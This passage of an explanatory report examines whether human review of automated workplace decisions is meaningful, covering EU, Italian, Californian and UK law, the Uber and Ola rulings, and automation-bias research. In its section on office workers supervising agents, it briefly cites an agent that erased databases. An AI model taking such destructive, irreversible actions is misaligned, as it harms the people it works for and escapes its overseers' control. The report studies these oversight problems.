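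Article 10 also protects overseers from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing their job. Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act contain no such protection. The protection matters at the delivery company because rejecting a recommendation takes the reviewer time and may annoy a manager who thinks the driver is a thief. If her bonus depends on clearing 40 files a day, she has a reason to approve the recommendations even if she has the authority to reject them. A platform that cut an overseer's pay because she overrode too many suspensions would very likely break Article 10.

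Article 11 adds review on request. It applies in stages:

1. The worker can ask for an explanation of any decision that an automated system took or supported. The platform must give it without undue delay and name a contact person who can discuss the facts and reasons.
2. If the platform restricts, suspends or terminates an account, refuses to pay for work or makes a similarly important decision, it must provide written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect.
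3. The worker can request a review. The platform has two weeks to answer in writing, with reasons that are precise enough to check.
4. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it without delay, and within two weeks at the latest. If correction is impossible, it must offer adequate compensation.

Fisher Phillips' *New EU Platform Work Directive Impacts Freelancers and Gig Economy* advises businesses to designate a contact person and prepare written statements of reasons. Written reasons matter because they let the worker see that there is something to contest. An innocent driver who reads that a scanner logged a parcel as delivered at 14:10 may be able to show that he was still on the motorway then.

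A courier who earns €120 a day and works five days a week loses €1,200 if a suspension lasts until the two-week deadline. The directive provides for compensation when the platform cannot correct a decision, but it does not specify whether a platform that restores an account must also pay for the lost days, which leaves that question to national law.

### Four countries met the deadline

A directive binds governments, which must write it into national law before workers can rely on it against a private company. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery drivers*, reported for EUobserver that all but four of the 27 member states missed the deadline of 2 December 2026. The Hungarian news site 444 names those four as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. In late November, Human Rights Watch had counted only Estonia, Italy and Slovakia.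 Lithuania may have finished its law in the last days before the deadline, or the two counts may have used different criteria.

Other states had taken partial steps. According to 444, about ten had finished their consultations or published work plans, and Bulgaria, Czechia and Sweden already met some of the requirements. Malta and Cyprus had earlier laws that give platform workers an employment status. Eight states, including Germany, had not even published a draft by late November, according to Human Rights Watch.

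A courier in Berlin therefore cannot yet hold a platform to the two-week deadline in Article 11. She can still invoke Article 22 of the GDPR, but that article sets no comparable deadline for reviewing a suspension. The Brussels Times reported that the European Commission urged governments to apply the directive "swiftly, fully and effectively" on the day of their deadline. The Commission can take governments that do not to the EU's Court of Justice, which in 2025 fined Germany €34 million for delays with a directive on whistle-blowers.

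Human Rights Watch suspects that some governments are holding back because they hope the EU will weaken the directive. Employers' groups have already asked the Commission to rewrite parts of it.

### The Quality Jobs Act

Even complete transposition would not help the delivery company's drivers, because they do not work through a platform. In December 2025, the European Parliament tried to close this gap with a resolution on human decisions at work, which asks the Commission to propose legislation. Playtech's *Quality Jobs Act și managerul algoritmic* (2026) stresses that the resolution creates no duty for employers. The Commission can decline such a request if it gives reasons.

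The Commission plans to address algorithmic management in a broader Quality Jobs Act, which will also cover telework, subcontracting and labour inspections. It had apparently not published a proposal by 3 December 2026, when Castania wrote in *In Europa serve un lavoro di qualità* that it was still preparing to present one that month.

The consultation gives some idea of what the proposal may contain. Infobae's *Bruselas consulta a sindicatos y patronales sobre la futura Ley de Empleo* (2026) reported that between 20 July and 28 September the Commission asked unions and employers about rules to make automated decisions transparent, put them under human supervision and prevent excessive monitoring. Money.ro's *UE pregătește noi reguli pentru piața muncii* reported that in August the Commission had not decided whether to give workers an explicit right to contest algorithmic decisions. Without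 that right, supervision would still leave the delivery drivers dependent on a reviewer who has no time to hear them.

The opinion article in Social Europe argues for an enforceable right to independent human review and a duty to suspend harmful systems. It also calls for unions to bargain over how systems are designed and introduced, because workers who only hear about a system shortly before it is installed cannot influence it. Bargaining could cover how many cases a reviewer handles, which the AI Act leaves to the employer.

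Workers are unlikely to get any of this soon. The Commission proposed the Platform Work Directive in December 2021, and the deadline for national laws came five years later. At that pace, rights proposed in December 2026 would reach workplaces at the end of 2031.

### When office workers supervise AI agents

These laws mostly assume that a system produces separate decisions, which a person can approve or reject one at a time. An AI agent instead plans a task, uses other programs to carry it out and takes many actions along the way.

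An accounts clerk might supervise agents that compare invoices with orders, correct the records and pay suppliers. Each agent takes one step a minute, and she needs 30 seconds to approve a step, so two agents take up all her time. If her employer gives her ten, she has six seconds per step, and the employer will probably drop the approvals and ask her to watch the agents instead. If she then reads each agent's log for five minutes in turn, she returns to the same agent after 45 minutes, when it has taken 45 more steps. A mistaken payment that once needed her approval now goes through unless she stops it.

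There is little research on how people do this work outside the laboratory. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who regularly use agents to write software. They oversaw agents in four ways. The developers set limits in advance, for instance by listing files that an agent must never delete. They drew up a plan with the agent and split the task into small pieces. They sometimes watched the agent at work, and they reviewed the result afterwards.

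Most of the developers never followed the agent's reasoning while it worked, and those who did look at the logs only skimmed them. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was because the developers assigned small tasks, which agents finished quickly. The developers relied on rough signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. Intervening was also awkward. One developer found that an agent did not recover after he corrected it, so he had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

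Reviewing code afterwards took more effort. Developers found unfamiliar code slow to read, and after every correction they felt they had to read all of it again in case the agent had changed something else. How closely they read depended on the stakes. One developer approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, while others let agents run freely on prototypes.

To save time, many developers checked something easier than the code. They read the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it, or they accepted code that passed its tests. They also skimmed summaries and trusted the agent on subjects they did not know. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these habits as necessary adaptations to systems that produce too much for anyone to read, though they call for debate about which ones are acceptable. Tests seem the most defensible substitute, provided a person has checked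 them. An agent's plan is weaker evidence, because it describes only what the agent was supposed to do.

The study calls for some caution because 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, so they capture an early stage of this work. Because the tasks were small, the study cannot show how well anyone watches ten agents for hours.

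Code usually does nothing until someone releases it, so a developer who reviews it after the agent has finished can still be in the loop. If she does nothing, the code stays a draft. Many office workers lack this advantage because an email to a customer or a payment to a supplier takes effect at once. A clerk who reads the log that evening will find any mistake too late to prevent it. Agents can also do irreversible damage to software when developers give them access to live systems. Dhanorkar and colleagues cite an agent from the company Replit that erased databases.

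Reviewing large volumes of AI output afterwards can also be dull and discouraging. Faas and colleagues followed eight university tutors for three months as they checked an AI learning assistant's conversations with 159 students. Each tutor had to give feedback on at least five conversations a week. The tutors disliked the repetition and could not tell whether their feedback changed anything. Their doubts had some basis, because the operators used the feedback only once to update the assistant. A new filter that let tutors choose which conversations to read made the work more interesting, but they still doubted that their feedback had any effect. Eight tutors are too few to generalise from, and the stakes were lower than in a dismissal, but overseers who see no effect from their corrections have little reason to keep looking for mistakes.

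Much of the work AI agents do falls outside the laws on automated decisions about workers. An agent that pays invoices or writes code is not normally a high-risk system under the AI Act, and its actions rarely concern an employee's job. The employer can therefore usually choose whether the overseer approves each step, monitors the agent as it works or reviews its actions afterwards. The employer has less choice if agents prepare dismissals, because SB 947's duty to corroborate can apply to each dismissal, even if one personnel officer supervises ten agents.

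## What makes a person's involvement real

A human reviewer may add nothing to a decision, whether she reviews it before, during or after it is made, because she has no power to reject it or no way of knowing that she should. Legislators try to exclude such cases by requiring "meaningful", "effective" or "autonomous" involvement, and courts have to work out what those words mean for a particular reviewer.

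### Four conditions

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. On their account, an overseer can reliably prevent a harm, and so be effective, only if four conditions hold: some available action would avert the harm (causal power), she knows about the danger and the action (epistemic access), she is able to carry the action out (self-control), and she wants to (fitting intentions).

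Causal power is the overseer's ability to affect the system or its effects. Suppose a call-centre supervisor notices that software has scored an agent poorly because a faulty headset cut off his recordings. She can type a comment, but payroll cuts his bonus without reading it. Sterz and colleagues call this a pseudo-option, like a stop button that does not work. They distinguish it from a real but unattractive option. An operator whose stop button would halt a whole production line still has causal power, even if she is reluctant to press it.

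Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to recognise the risk and choose an action that would reduce it. A personnel officer may be free to reject any dismissal, but if his screen shows only a name, a risk score of 87 and two buttons, he cannot tell which dismissals to reject. He does not need complete knowledge, but besides understanding the software he may need to know facts about the workplace, such as which absences the company normally excuses.

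Self-control means that the overseer can choose any course open to her and follow it through. Suppose a warehouse operator sees a robot heading for a colleague, knows where the stop button is and wants to press it, but freezes in panic. She lacks only self-control. Exhaustion and boredom are probably more common causes of losing self-control than panic. Sterz and colleagues give the example of watching a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind would wander. An overseer whose mind wanders usually loses epistemic access too, because she stops noticing what the machines are doing.

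Fitting intentions are the ones the role calls for. A store manager who has to cut two posts by the end of the month lacks them if he reads a file, sees that the software mistook a staff discount for theft, and approves the dismissal anyway. The job itself can also create such a conflict. Sterz and colleagues describe a personnel manager who must invite only the best candidates to interview and also correct unfairness in the software's assessments. If the only way to correct the unfairness is to invite people who look less suitable, she cannot do both.

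On their account, the first three conditions together also make a person morally responsible for the outcome. The store manager is therefore responsible for the dismissal, but the call-centre supervisor is not responsible for the lost bonus.

The delivery company's reviewer can reject any recommendation, and nothing suggests that she is inattentive or biased. But she lacks the knowledge to judge most of the cases, because for 30 of the 40 drivers she has one minute to do 45 minutes' work. A more senior title would not give her that knowledge.

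The conditions can also affect one another. In an experiment on a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. This result concerns how knowledgeable they felt, so it does not prove that powerless overseers know less, but someone who believes she cannot change a decision has little reason to study the file.

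Sterz and colleagues leave open how much power or knowledge is "sufficient", because overseeing a factory robot requires different amounts than overseeing a tool for ranking applicants. Their account is therefore more useful as a list of questions than as a legal threshold. A court could use it to find out what a reviewer lacked, but would still have to decide how much she needed.

### Italy's effective and autonomous decision-maker

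Article 41 of Italy's Legislative Decree 179/2026, in force since 23 October 2026, applies when employers use AI in decisions to start, change or end an employment relationship, including disciplinary measures and performance assessments. According to National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace*, a natural person with "effective and autonomous" decision-making powers must make the final decision. The employee cannot waive this protection by consenting.

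"Effective" power resembles causal power. "Autonomous" seems to add a further requirement, since a manager whose company orders her to follow the software has little autonomy even if her reject button works. According to the explanatory report that accompanied the draft decree (Senato della Repubblica, *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale*, 2026), the person should also be able to re-examine the premises of the algorithm's assessment, which requires knowing what those premises are.

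According to the same report, she should give adequate reasons when she departs from the software's result. This could discourage rejections if approvals need no explanation. Sterz and colleagues warn that overseers who must file a report after each override may let a bad output stand if they doubt they can justify rejecting it. An employer can avoid this by requiring reasons for approvals too.

A decision that breaches Article 41 is void. The draft applied this only to dismissals, but the final text also covers other decisions by employers. Under Italian law, a worker whose dismissal is void can generally claim reinstatement and back pay, which is far more than the $500 civil penalty in California's SB 947.

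If the delivery company operated in Italy and its reviewer approved 40 dismissals without reading them, all 40 would probably be void, including those of the 36 drivers who did commit fraud. This rule gives the company a strong reason to check every file, though reinstating the 36 may look perverse. If only innocent drivers had a remedy, each of the other four would have to prove that he had done nothing wrong. The company could presumably repeat the process with a proper review if the time limits for disciplinary action allowed it.

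Ettore Di Stefano, an employment lawyer quoted in Avvenire's *Intelligenza artificiale e obblighi aziendali* (2026), says that the company must show a real process behind the algorithm's decision, with defined roles for those who assess the case and decide. A human signature will not be enough. Employees can also ask for a person to explain intelligibly what the AI contributed and what the main parameters were, which a reviewer who never opened the file would struggle to do.

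Article 41 does not cover searching for and selecting candidates, even if software excludes someone from the next stage. Dagnino, in *Nuove regole per IA e lavoro*, accepts that this is pragmatic, because screening is one of AI's main uses in recruitment and often involves no human. He objects that exclusion affects a candidate just as much early in the process as late. He also asks whether software could narrow the field to two people and recommend one, leaving only the final choice to a person.

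Dagnino sees another loophole in the wording. The amended text refers to a "final" decision as well as a "definitive" one, and he fears that employers will use the difference to escape the ban outside recruitment. An employer might argue, for example, that an automated suspension before a disciplinary hearing is not a final decision.

Dagnino considers the ban a modest addition to Article 22 of the GDPR, which already prohibits most of these decisions. The ban mainly removes the exception for decisions necessary for a contract. Dagnino also reads it as applying only to systems that the EU AI Act classes as high-risk, though Legal 500's *AI At Workplace* (2026) does not mention this limit. The difference may matter little for dismissal software, since the Act's high-risk list covers most AI used to dismiss workers. A lack of authority may be a more serious weakness. According to Dagnino, parliament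 had given the government no specific mandate to regulate these decisions, so the ban could be challenged as unconstitutional.

### California's privacy regulations and the UK test

California's privacy regulations on automated decision-making require the reviewer to know how to interpret and use the technology's output. She must also analyse that output along with any other information relevant to the decision, and have the authority to change the decision based on her analysis.

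This definition determines whether the rules on automated decisions apply, because they cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions, including hiring, allocating work, setting pay and dismissing people, must comply by 1 January 2027. They will have to notify people before using it, give them information on request and, in many cases, let them opt out. A business with a qualifying reviewer avoids these duties, so it has an incentive to claim that its reviewer qualifies.

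The privacy regulations require more of a reviewer than SB 947's duty to corroborate does. If the delivery company's reviewer compares each accusation only with the scan log, she may satisfy SB 947 but probably not the regulations, because the van's location records and the driver's account are also relevant.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. The Act does not define "meaningful" further, but ministers can add detail by regulation.

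The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, explained more clearly what reviewers should do in guidance it wrote before the Act. They should weigh the system's recommendation and consider all the available data and additional factors. They need the authority and competence to reject the recommendation. The regulator also warns that if reviewers routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its outputs, their decisions may count as solely automated.

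| | Power | Knowledge | Self-control and intentions | If nobody was meaningfully involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, Article 41 | Effective and autonomous power to decide | Implied by the power to re-examine the assessment | "Autonomous" may exclude someone under orders to follow the software | The decision is void |
| California's privacy regulations | Authority to change the decision | Ability to interpret the output, and analysis of other relevant information | Not addressed | Duties of notice, access and, often, opt-out apply |
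| UK Act and earlier guidance | Authority to reject the recommendation | Competence, and consideration of all available data | Involvement must be active | The decision is usually lawful, but safeguards apply |

The last column shows a large difference between Italy and the UK. In the UK, an employer can usually let software decide alone if the employer informs the worker and lets her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data. A UK employer that fails the test may therefore owe the worker those safeguards for a dismissal that would be void in Italy.

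None of these laws directly addresses whether the reviewer was exhausted or had a reason to want the wrong result. The AI Act comes closer by requiring employers to support their overseers, as does the Platform Work Directive by banning employers from punishing overseers for doing their job. Power and knowledge are also easier to prove. A job description can show the reviewer's authority, and a computer log can show which records she opened, but her motives may leave no trace.

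### What Uber and Ola could prove

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on drivers' claims against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola, and considered what companies must prove. Uber had deactivated the accounts of drivers in the UK and Portugal over alleged fraud. It said that its software only flagged suspicious activity, that a specialist team in Kraków then investigated, and that it deactivated a driver only if two team members agreed.

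A lower court had accepted this account in 2021, but the Court of Appeal did not. Uber had not shown what qualifications and knowledge the Kraków staff had, and it had given too little evidence about their part in the decisions. The court concluded that Uber had not proved their involvement was much more than a "purely symbolic act". It ordered Uber to give drivers information about the logic behind the automated decisions.

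The Ola case was mainly about drivers' access to their data. The court required Ola to explain how it used fraud probability scores and earnings profiles in automated decisions that affected drivers' work. An opaque score can affect even drivers who keep their accounts, because it can influence which rides they receive.

Uber had to prove that its Kraków staff had investigated thoroughly, and a description of its general procedure was not enough. They may have done so, and the ruling does not establish that they approved everything without looking. The staff had the power to prevent a deactivation, since Uber said that two of them had to agree. The doubt was about what they knew and did, which is also what the delivery company would have to document.

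For each driver, the company could record which evidence the reviewer opened, how long she spent on it, what the driver said and why she reached her conclusion. The words "reviewed and approved" would add little, especially if they appeared in all 40 files. Better records would also help the reviewer if the company later blamed her for a mistake she could not have seen in the data it gave her.

### A reviewer who always agrees

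Suppose a reviewer checks ten accusations properly, finds them all correct and approves them. Her involvement is real even though she changed nothing, because she had the power to reject any of them and would have done so if the van's location records had contradicted the scan log. None of the four conditions requires her to disagree, since they all concern what she was able and willing to do.

A reviewer who checks the files carefully but always agrees with the software may be hard to classify in law. From the outside, a company that dismisses every driver its software accuses looks much like the lenders in the SCHUFA case, whether or not its reviewer checks the files. The best answer is that a careful reviewer relies on independent records that happen to confirm the output and does not draw strongly on the output itself, but she can show this only if she kept those records.

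### A reviewer measured on speed

A second reviewer can reject any recommendation, but her employer judges her by how many files she closes. At the delivery company, a target of ten files a day would leave time for proper checks, but a target of 40 would not.

A target of 12 would be less obviously harmful. She would have 40 minutes for each 45-minute check, so she could do most of the work but would gain by cutting it short. If a rejection also meant writing a report and calling the depot, approving a doubtful file would be the quickest way to reach the target. The target would then affect what she intends to do as well as what she knows.

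A reviewer whose pay depends on approving files would still have real authority, because under Sterz and colleagues' distinction, rejecting a recommendation remains an option even when it is unattractive. A test based only on whether she may reject a recommendation would therefore miss the problem. Italian workers could argue that her pay arrangement means she is not autonomous. In California, the better argument would be that she did not analyse the relevant information.

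Time limits can also hinder people who try to oversee a system properly. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), experts in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the system's typical weaknesses or concentrate on borderline cases. The study recorded participants' opinions of these methods, so it does not show which one finds the most errors.

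Concentrating human review on borderline cases may suit exam marking, where a missed error might lower a student's mark by one point, but it is harder to defend for dismissals. A driver whom the software flags for wrongdoing with high confidence also needs a proper check, especially if the confidence comes from a faulty scanner.

### A committee that signs together

Three managers who sign a dismissal may be no more reliable than one, because each may assume that the others have read the file. Even if one of them reads it carefully, the committee's rules determine whether that person can change anything.

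Suppose each of the three managers independently reads one file in four, spots any mistake in it, and approves the rest unread. If a dismissal needs all three signatures, one manager who reads the file can stop a mistaken dismissal, and at least one will read it 58% of the time. If a dismissal needs only two votes, a lone reader is outvoted by the two who did not read the file. At least two managers will read the same file only 16% of the time, so the committee would stop fewer mistakes than one manager working alone, who would stop 25%.

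Even when a decision requires unanimity, people may read less because they share the task. If three managers each independently read one file in ten, there is a 27% chance that at least one of them reads a given file. The company would have three signatures but about the same protection as from one manager who reads a quarter of the files.

Sterz and colleagues hold that several people can share responsibility if each has enough power, knowledge and self-control. The sensible test for a committee is therefore whether at least one member meets all four conditions and can stop the decision by objecting. Uber's two-person rule formally gave each employee that power, but the court still wanted to know what they contributed to the decision.

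### What agreement rates can show

An agreement rate is the share of recommendations that a reviewer approves. On its own, it is little help in judging whether the reviewer's involvement is real, though regulators and employers may find it attractive because software can calculate it.

A reviewer at the delivery company who caught all four of the day's mistakes and approved the other 36 recommendations would have an agreement rate of 90%. A reviewer who rejected four files at random would have the same rate, but over a five-day week she would on average stop only two of the 20 mistakes and clear 18 drivers who had committed fraud. An employer that required reviewers to reject a tenth of all recommendations could easily get random rejections like these.

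Rejections can also be a poor sign of real involvement because, as Sterz and colleagues note, people in badly designed jobs sometimes override a system's outputs to feel needed. Such a reviewer would agree with the system less often than a colleague who reads every file and approves the accurate ones, but her overrides would not protect anyone.

An approval rate of 100% is suspicious only if the software makes enough mistakes. Suppose each recommendation has a one in ten chance of being wrong, independently of the others. A reviewer who catches every mistake would then approve all 40 of a day's recommendations on only about 1.5% of days, so a month of complete agreement would be strong evidence that she is missing errors. If the chance were one in 100, she would approve all 40 on about two days in three.

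The rate is therefore useful only with an independent estimate of how often the software is wrong. The delivery company could have a specialist fully investigate a random sample of 50 accusations. If the specialist found five mistakes and the reviewer had approved all 50, her approvals added no protection in those cases. The result would not show why she missed the mistakes. She might have been careless, or never had access to the records that exposed them.

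The company can test her more directly by slipping cases with known errors into her queue. A reviewer who catches half of all mistakes would miss ten in a row only about once in 1,000 attempts. If she approved all ten, the company would have good reason to think that she catches far fewer than half of such errors. But if the planted errors were obvious, the test would make her look better than she is at finding the software's real errors.

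## Why overseers rely too much on the system

A reviewer who approves ten planted errors in a row may be careless, or she may have grown used to software that is nearly always right. Psychologists studied such lapses in cockpits and control rooms long before employers used software to recommend dismissals. They distinguish automation bias, which is following a system despite contrary evidence, from complacency, which is checking a system less because it has usually worked.

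Suppose software reports that a warehouse worker missed three shifts without explanation. A personnel officer who reads the worker's sick note and approves a warning anyway shows automation bias. If he never opens the note because the software's last hundred reports were correct, he is complacent. Complacency can also hide automation bias, because a person who has stopped checking rarely sees evidence that contradicts the system.

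### Omission, commission and reasonable reliance

An overseer makes an error of omission by missing a problem that the system did not flag. For example, a control-room technician might overlook rising pressure in a tank because no alarm has sounded. An overseer makes an error of commission by following a wrong output, as when a technician shuts down a healthy pump because an alarm went off, even though the gauge beside it reads normal.

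Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, link missing advice to complacency and incorrect advice to automation bias. The match is not perfect, since a technician who follows incorrect advice to shut down a pump may do so simply because he did not look at the gauge.

The delivery company's reviewer can make only errors of commission, because her queue contains only drivers the software has flagged. If the software misses a thief, she never sees the file. A machine operator can make errors of both omission and commission.

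Relying on a system that is usually right is often sensible. A payroll clerk is right not to recalculate every payslip by hand, because payroll software seldom gets the arithmetic wrong. But she relies on it too much if she lets through a €40,000 payslip for a part-time cleaner. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe appropriate reliance as intervening when outputs are wrong while trusting a system that works well. This is difficult because the overseer has to decide whether to intervene before she knows whether the output is wrong.

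### A simulated flight with an imperfect aid

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the best-known experiment on automation bias in 1999. Earlier experiments had shown that people miss things when they use automated aids. People also miss things without aids, so the researchers compared performance on the same task with and without one. The figures below come from Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA.

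Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft for a little over an hour. Each student used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a waypoint. There were 100 of these events. Half the students had an aid that announced the events and displayed the right response. The experimenters told these students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and the map were always accurate.

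The aid failed to announce six events. Students who had it missed 2.44 of the six on average (41%), while students without it missed only 0.18 (3%). (Skitka also gives an accuracy of 65% for the students with the aid, but her totals for the whole session fit 2.44 misses, which would make it 59%.)

On six other occasions, the aid displayed an instruction that the instruments contradicted. The students followed these instructions 65% of the time. Almost a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none.

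On average, these students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. Those who made more errors tended to agree that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and waypoints. They answered after the flight, so some may have been explaining their behaviour to themselves, but the answers fit the idea that they treated the gauges as someone else's job.

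The aid still improved the students' overall results. Those who had it responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for those without it. They got about 11 more right on the 88 events where the aid worked and about six fewer on the 12 where it did not. They were right to rely on the aid if every event matters equally, even though they relied on it too much, but not if one of the missed events is a fire.

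The participants were students earning course credit, and nobody could get hurt, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often a pilot or a personnel officer would make the same mistakes. The comparison between the two groups is stronger evidence, because both faced the same six unannounced events and only one group had an aid.

### Attention moves to other tasks

Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research on both problems in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They found that complacency occurs when people do several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. The students had to correct the joystick constantly, while the automation seemed to be taking care of the gauges.

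On this account, an overseer learns to be complacent. A depot manager who approves rosters between phone calls may check each one carefully in the first week. But the calls keep interrupting him, so he starts to skim. The rosters are nearly always fine, so nothing goes wrong, and each uneventful day gives him a little more reason to skim. By the time a roster gives a driver two overlapping shifts, the manager may not be reading the rosters at all.

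Parasuraman and Manzey argue that automation bias and complacency overlap because both depend on attention. Someone can look at the evidence against an output without taking it in. Similarly, Bainbridge (1983) notes in *Ironies of Automation* that requiring plant operators to keep a log may not keep them alert, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Attention also fades when little happens. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, cites experiments from around 1950 on watching for rare signals. She concludes that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Operators' shifts are often much longer. She therefore argues that alarms have to detect unlikely faults, which leaves the question of who will notice when an alarm stops working.

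### Bainbridge on skills that fade

Bainbridge's main argument is about operators who supervise an automated plant and must take over when it fails. Designers automate a process because they consider operators unreliable, then leave those operators whatever tasks the designers could not automate, which usually include handling emergencies.

An operator needs practice to control a process well by hand. Experienced operators bring it to a new level with as few adjustments as possible, while inexperienced ones overshoot and have to correct. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may handle the controls like a beginner. He will be out of practice at the worst time, since he takes over only when something unusual has gone wrong.

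The overseer also lacks recent knowledge of the process. Bainbridge reports that operators who controlled plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over within seconds cannot do that. The automatic controls may also have hidden the fault by compensating for it. On a China Airlines flight that lost power in one engine, the autopilot corrected for the loss, which concealed it from the crew. When they switched the autopilot off, the aircraft rolled and fell steeply.

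Bainbridge calls it "an impossible task" for a person to check a computer that decides faster than they can and takes more factors into account. The operator cannot verify each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. She also asks whose judgement should prevail when the operator and the computer disagree, if the employer installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough.

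Only some of this applies to decisions about workers. The delivery company's reviewer doesn't have to keep pace with a chemical reaction, and she can check an accusation properly with 45 minutes. But investigating theft is also a skill. A manager who used to interview drivers and compare records himself may recognise a faulty scanner at once. A successor who has only read the software's conclusions may not know that scanners fail in this way. Bainbridge reports a similar worry about the automated plants of her time, which depended on the skills of people who had once run them by hand.

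Her paper is more than 40 years old and is based on other people's research and her own knowledge of industry, not on an experiment. Its least intuitive conclusion is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

### Agreeing takes less effort

An alert, skilled overseer can still approve a wrong output because rejecting it is more work. At the delivery company, approving a file takes one click, while finding grounds to reject it can take 45 minutes.

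*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data using suggestions from an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort. People with favourable attitudes towards AI also corrected fewer mistakes. Labelling data is a low-stakes task, and someone deciding on a dismissal might try harder. But correcting the system in a dismissal case also takes far more work.

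Checking an output can be laborious, even before anyone corrects it. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, people defer to an algorithm more as its output becomes harder to verify independently. This is a problem for employers who buy software to handle complicated cases, because overseers are most likely to defer to it in those cases.

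According to the same review, explaining an AI system's output does not consistently reduce automation bias, and sometimes makes people trust a wrong recommendation more. At the delivery company, the on-screen explanation "parcel scanned as delivered at 14:10, customer reports non-delivery" would look like a reason to approve the penalty, even if the scanner was at fault.

### What training and expertise change

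Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in both experts and novices. Simple practice did not remove complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias.

A second experiment in Skitka's report to NASA fits this conclusion. In it, 144 students did the flight task, and half of the crews had one person while the other half had two. Some students were told that they could check the aid's instructions against the instruments, and others that they had to. A third group was also told about errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them. Half of the students saw the word "Verify" with every instruction.

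| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| Students could verify the instructions | 3.84 |
| Students had to verify the instructions | 3.31 |
| Students had to verify them and learned about both kinds of error | 2.59 |

Only the explanation of the errors made a statistically significant difference, reducing errors of commission by about a third compared with the ordinary training. Students who received it still followed more than two in five of the wrong instructions. None of the training reduced errors of omission, which averaged 1.85 out of six. The "Verify" prompt and the second crew member had no measurable effect on either kind of error. A company that adds a reminder to its approval screen, or a second signature to its dismissal form, should therefore not assume it has dealt with the problem.

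Long professional experience helps more, but it does not remove the effect either. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists. Each radiologist read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build confidence in the system, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

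| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions about twice as often as the others, but still gave the wrong rating more than half the time. The table compares right suggestions with wrong ones, so part of each gap may exist because the right suggestions helped. The researchers made up the suggestions, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to advice they attribute to AI, not how they work with a real product.

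### Experiments with newer AI systems

Most of the recent experiments on experts come from medicine. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals. Correct AI advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely (presumably in terms of odds, because a probability above 10% cannot rise tenfold). Wrong advice made the professionals significantly less accurate than they were without any advice, which the mammography experiment did not show.

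Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, seem to have similar effects. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians who used a state-of-the-art language model showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* also reports a sign of overreliance, in a test where an AI system made suggestions while physicians were still questioning a simulated patient. Fluent and confident language might make the problem worse. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes this concern as plausible, but the studies it covers did not test it directly.

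By contrast, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in ordinary medical practice, found little evidence that physicians simply adopted a chatbot's assessments of their patients. The researchers trained a classifier to tell from physicians' notes which of them had the chatbot's help, and it did little better than guessing. They also found no significant differences between the two groups in history-taking, physical examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment plans. They regard these results as compelling evidence that the physicians did not copy the chatbot.

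The trial weakens the idea that professionals stop using their own judgement as soon as an AI system is available. It provides less evidence about how they respond to wrong advice. If the chatbot's assessments were mostly what a physician would have written anyway, copying them would be hard to detect, and a few harmful cases would hardly affect the average. The laboratory experiments contain far more errors than a useful product would. In the mammography experiment, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong. None of these studies measured how often professionals catch the occasional mistake of a good system after months of use, which is the situation most overseers are in.

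### Discernment and reluctance

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study judgements under uncertainty, separates two reasons a reviewer might let errors through. She may be unable to tell wrong recommendations from right ones, or she may be reluctant to reject anything.

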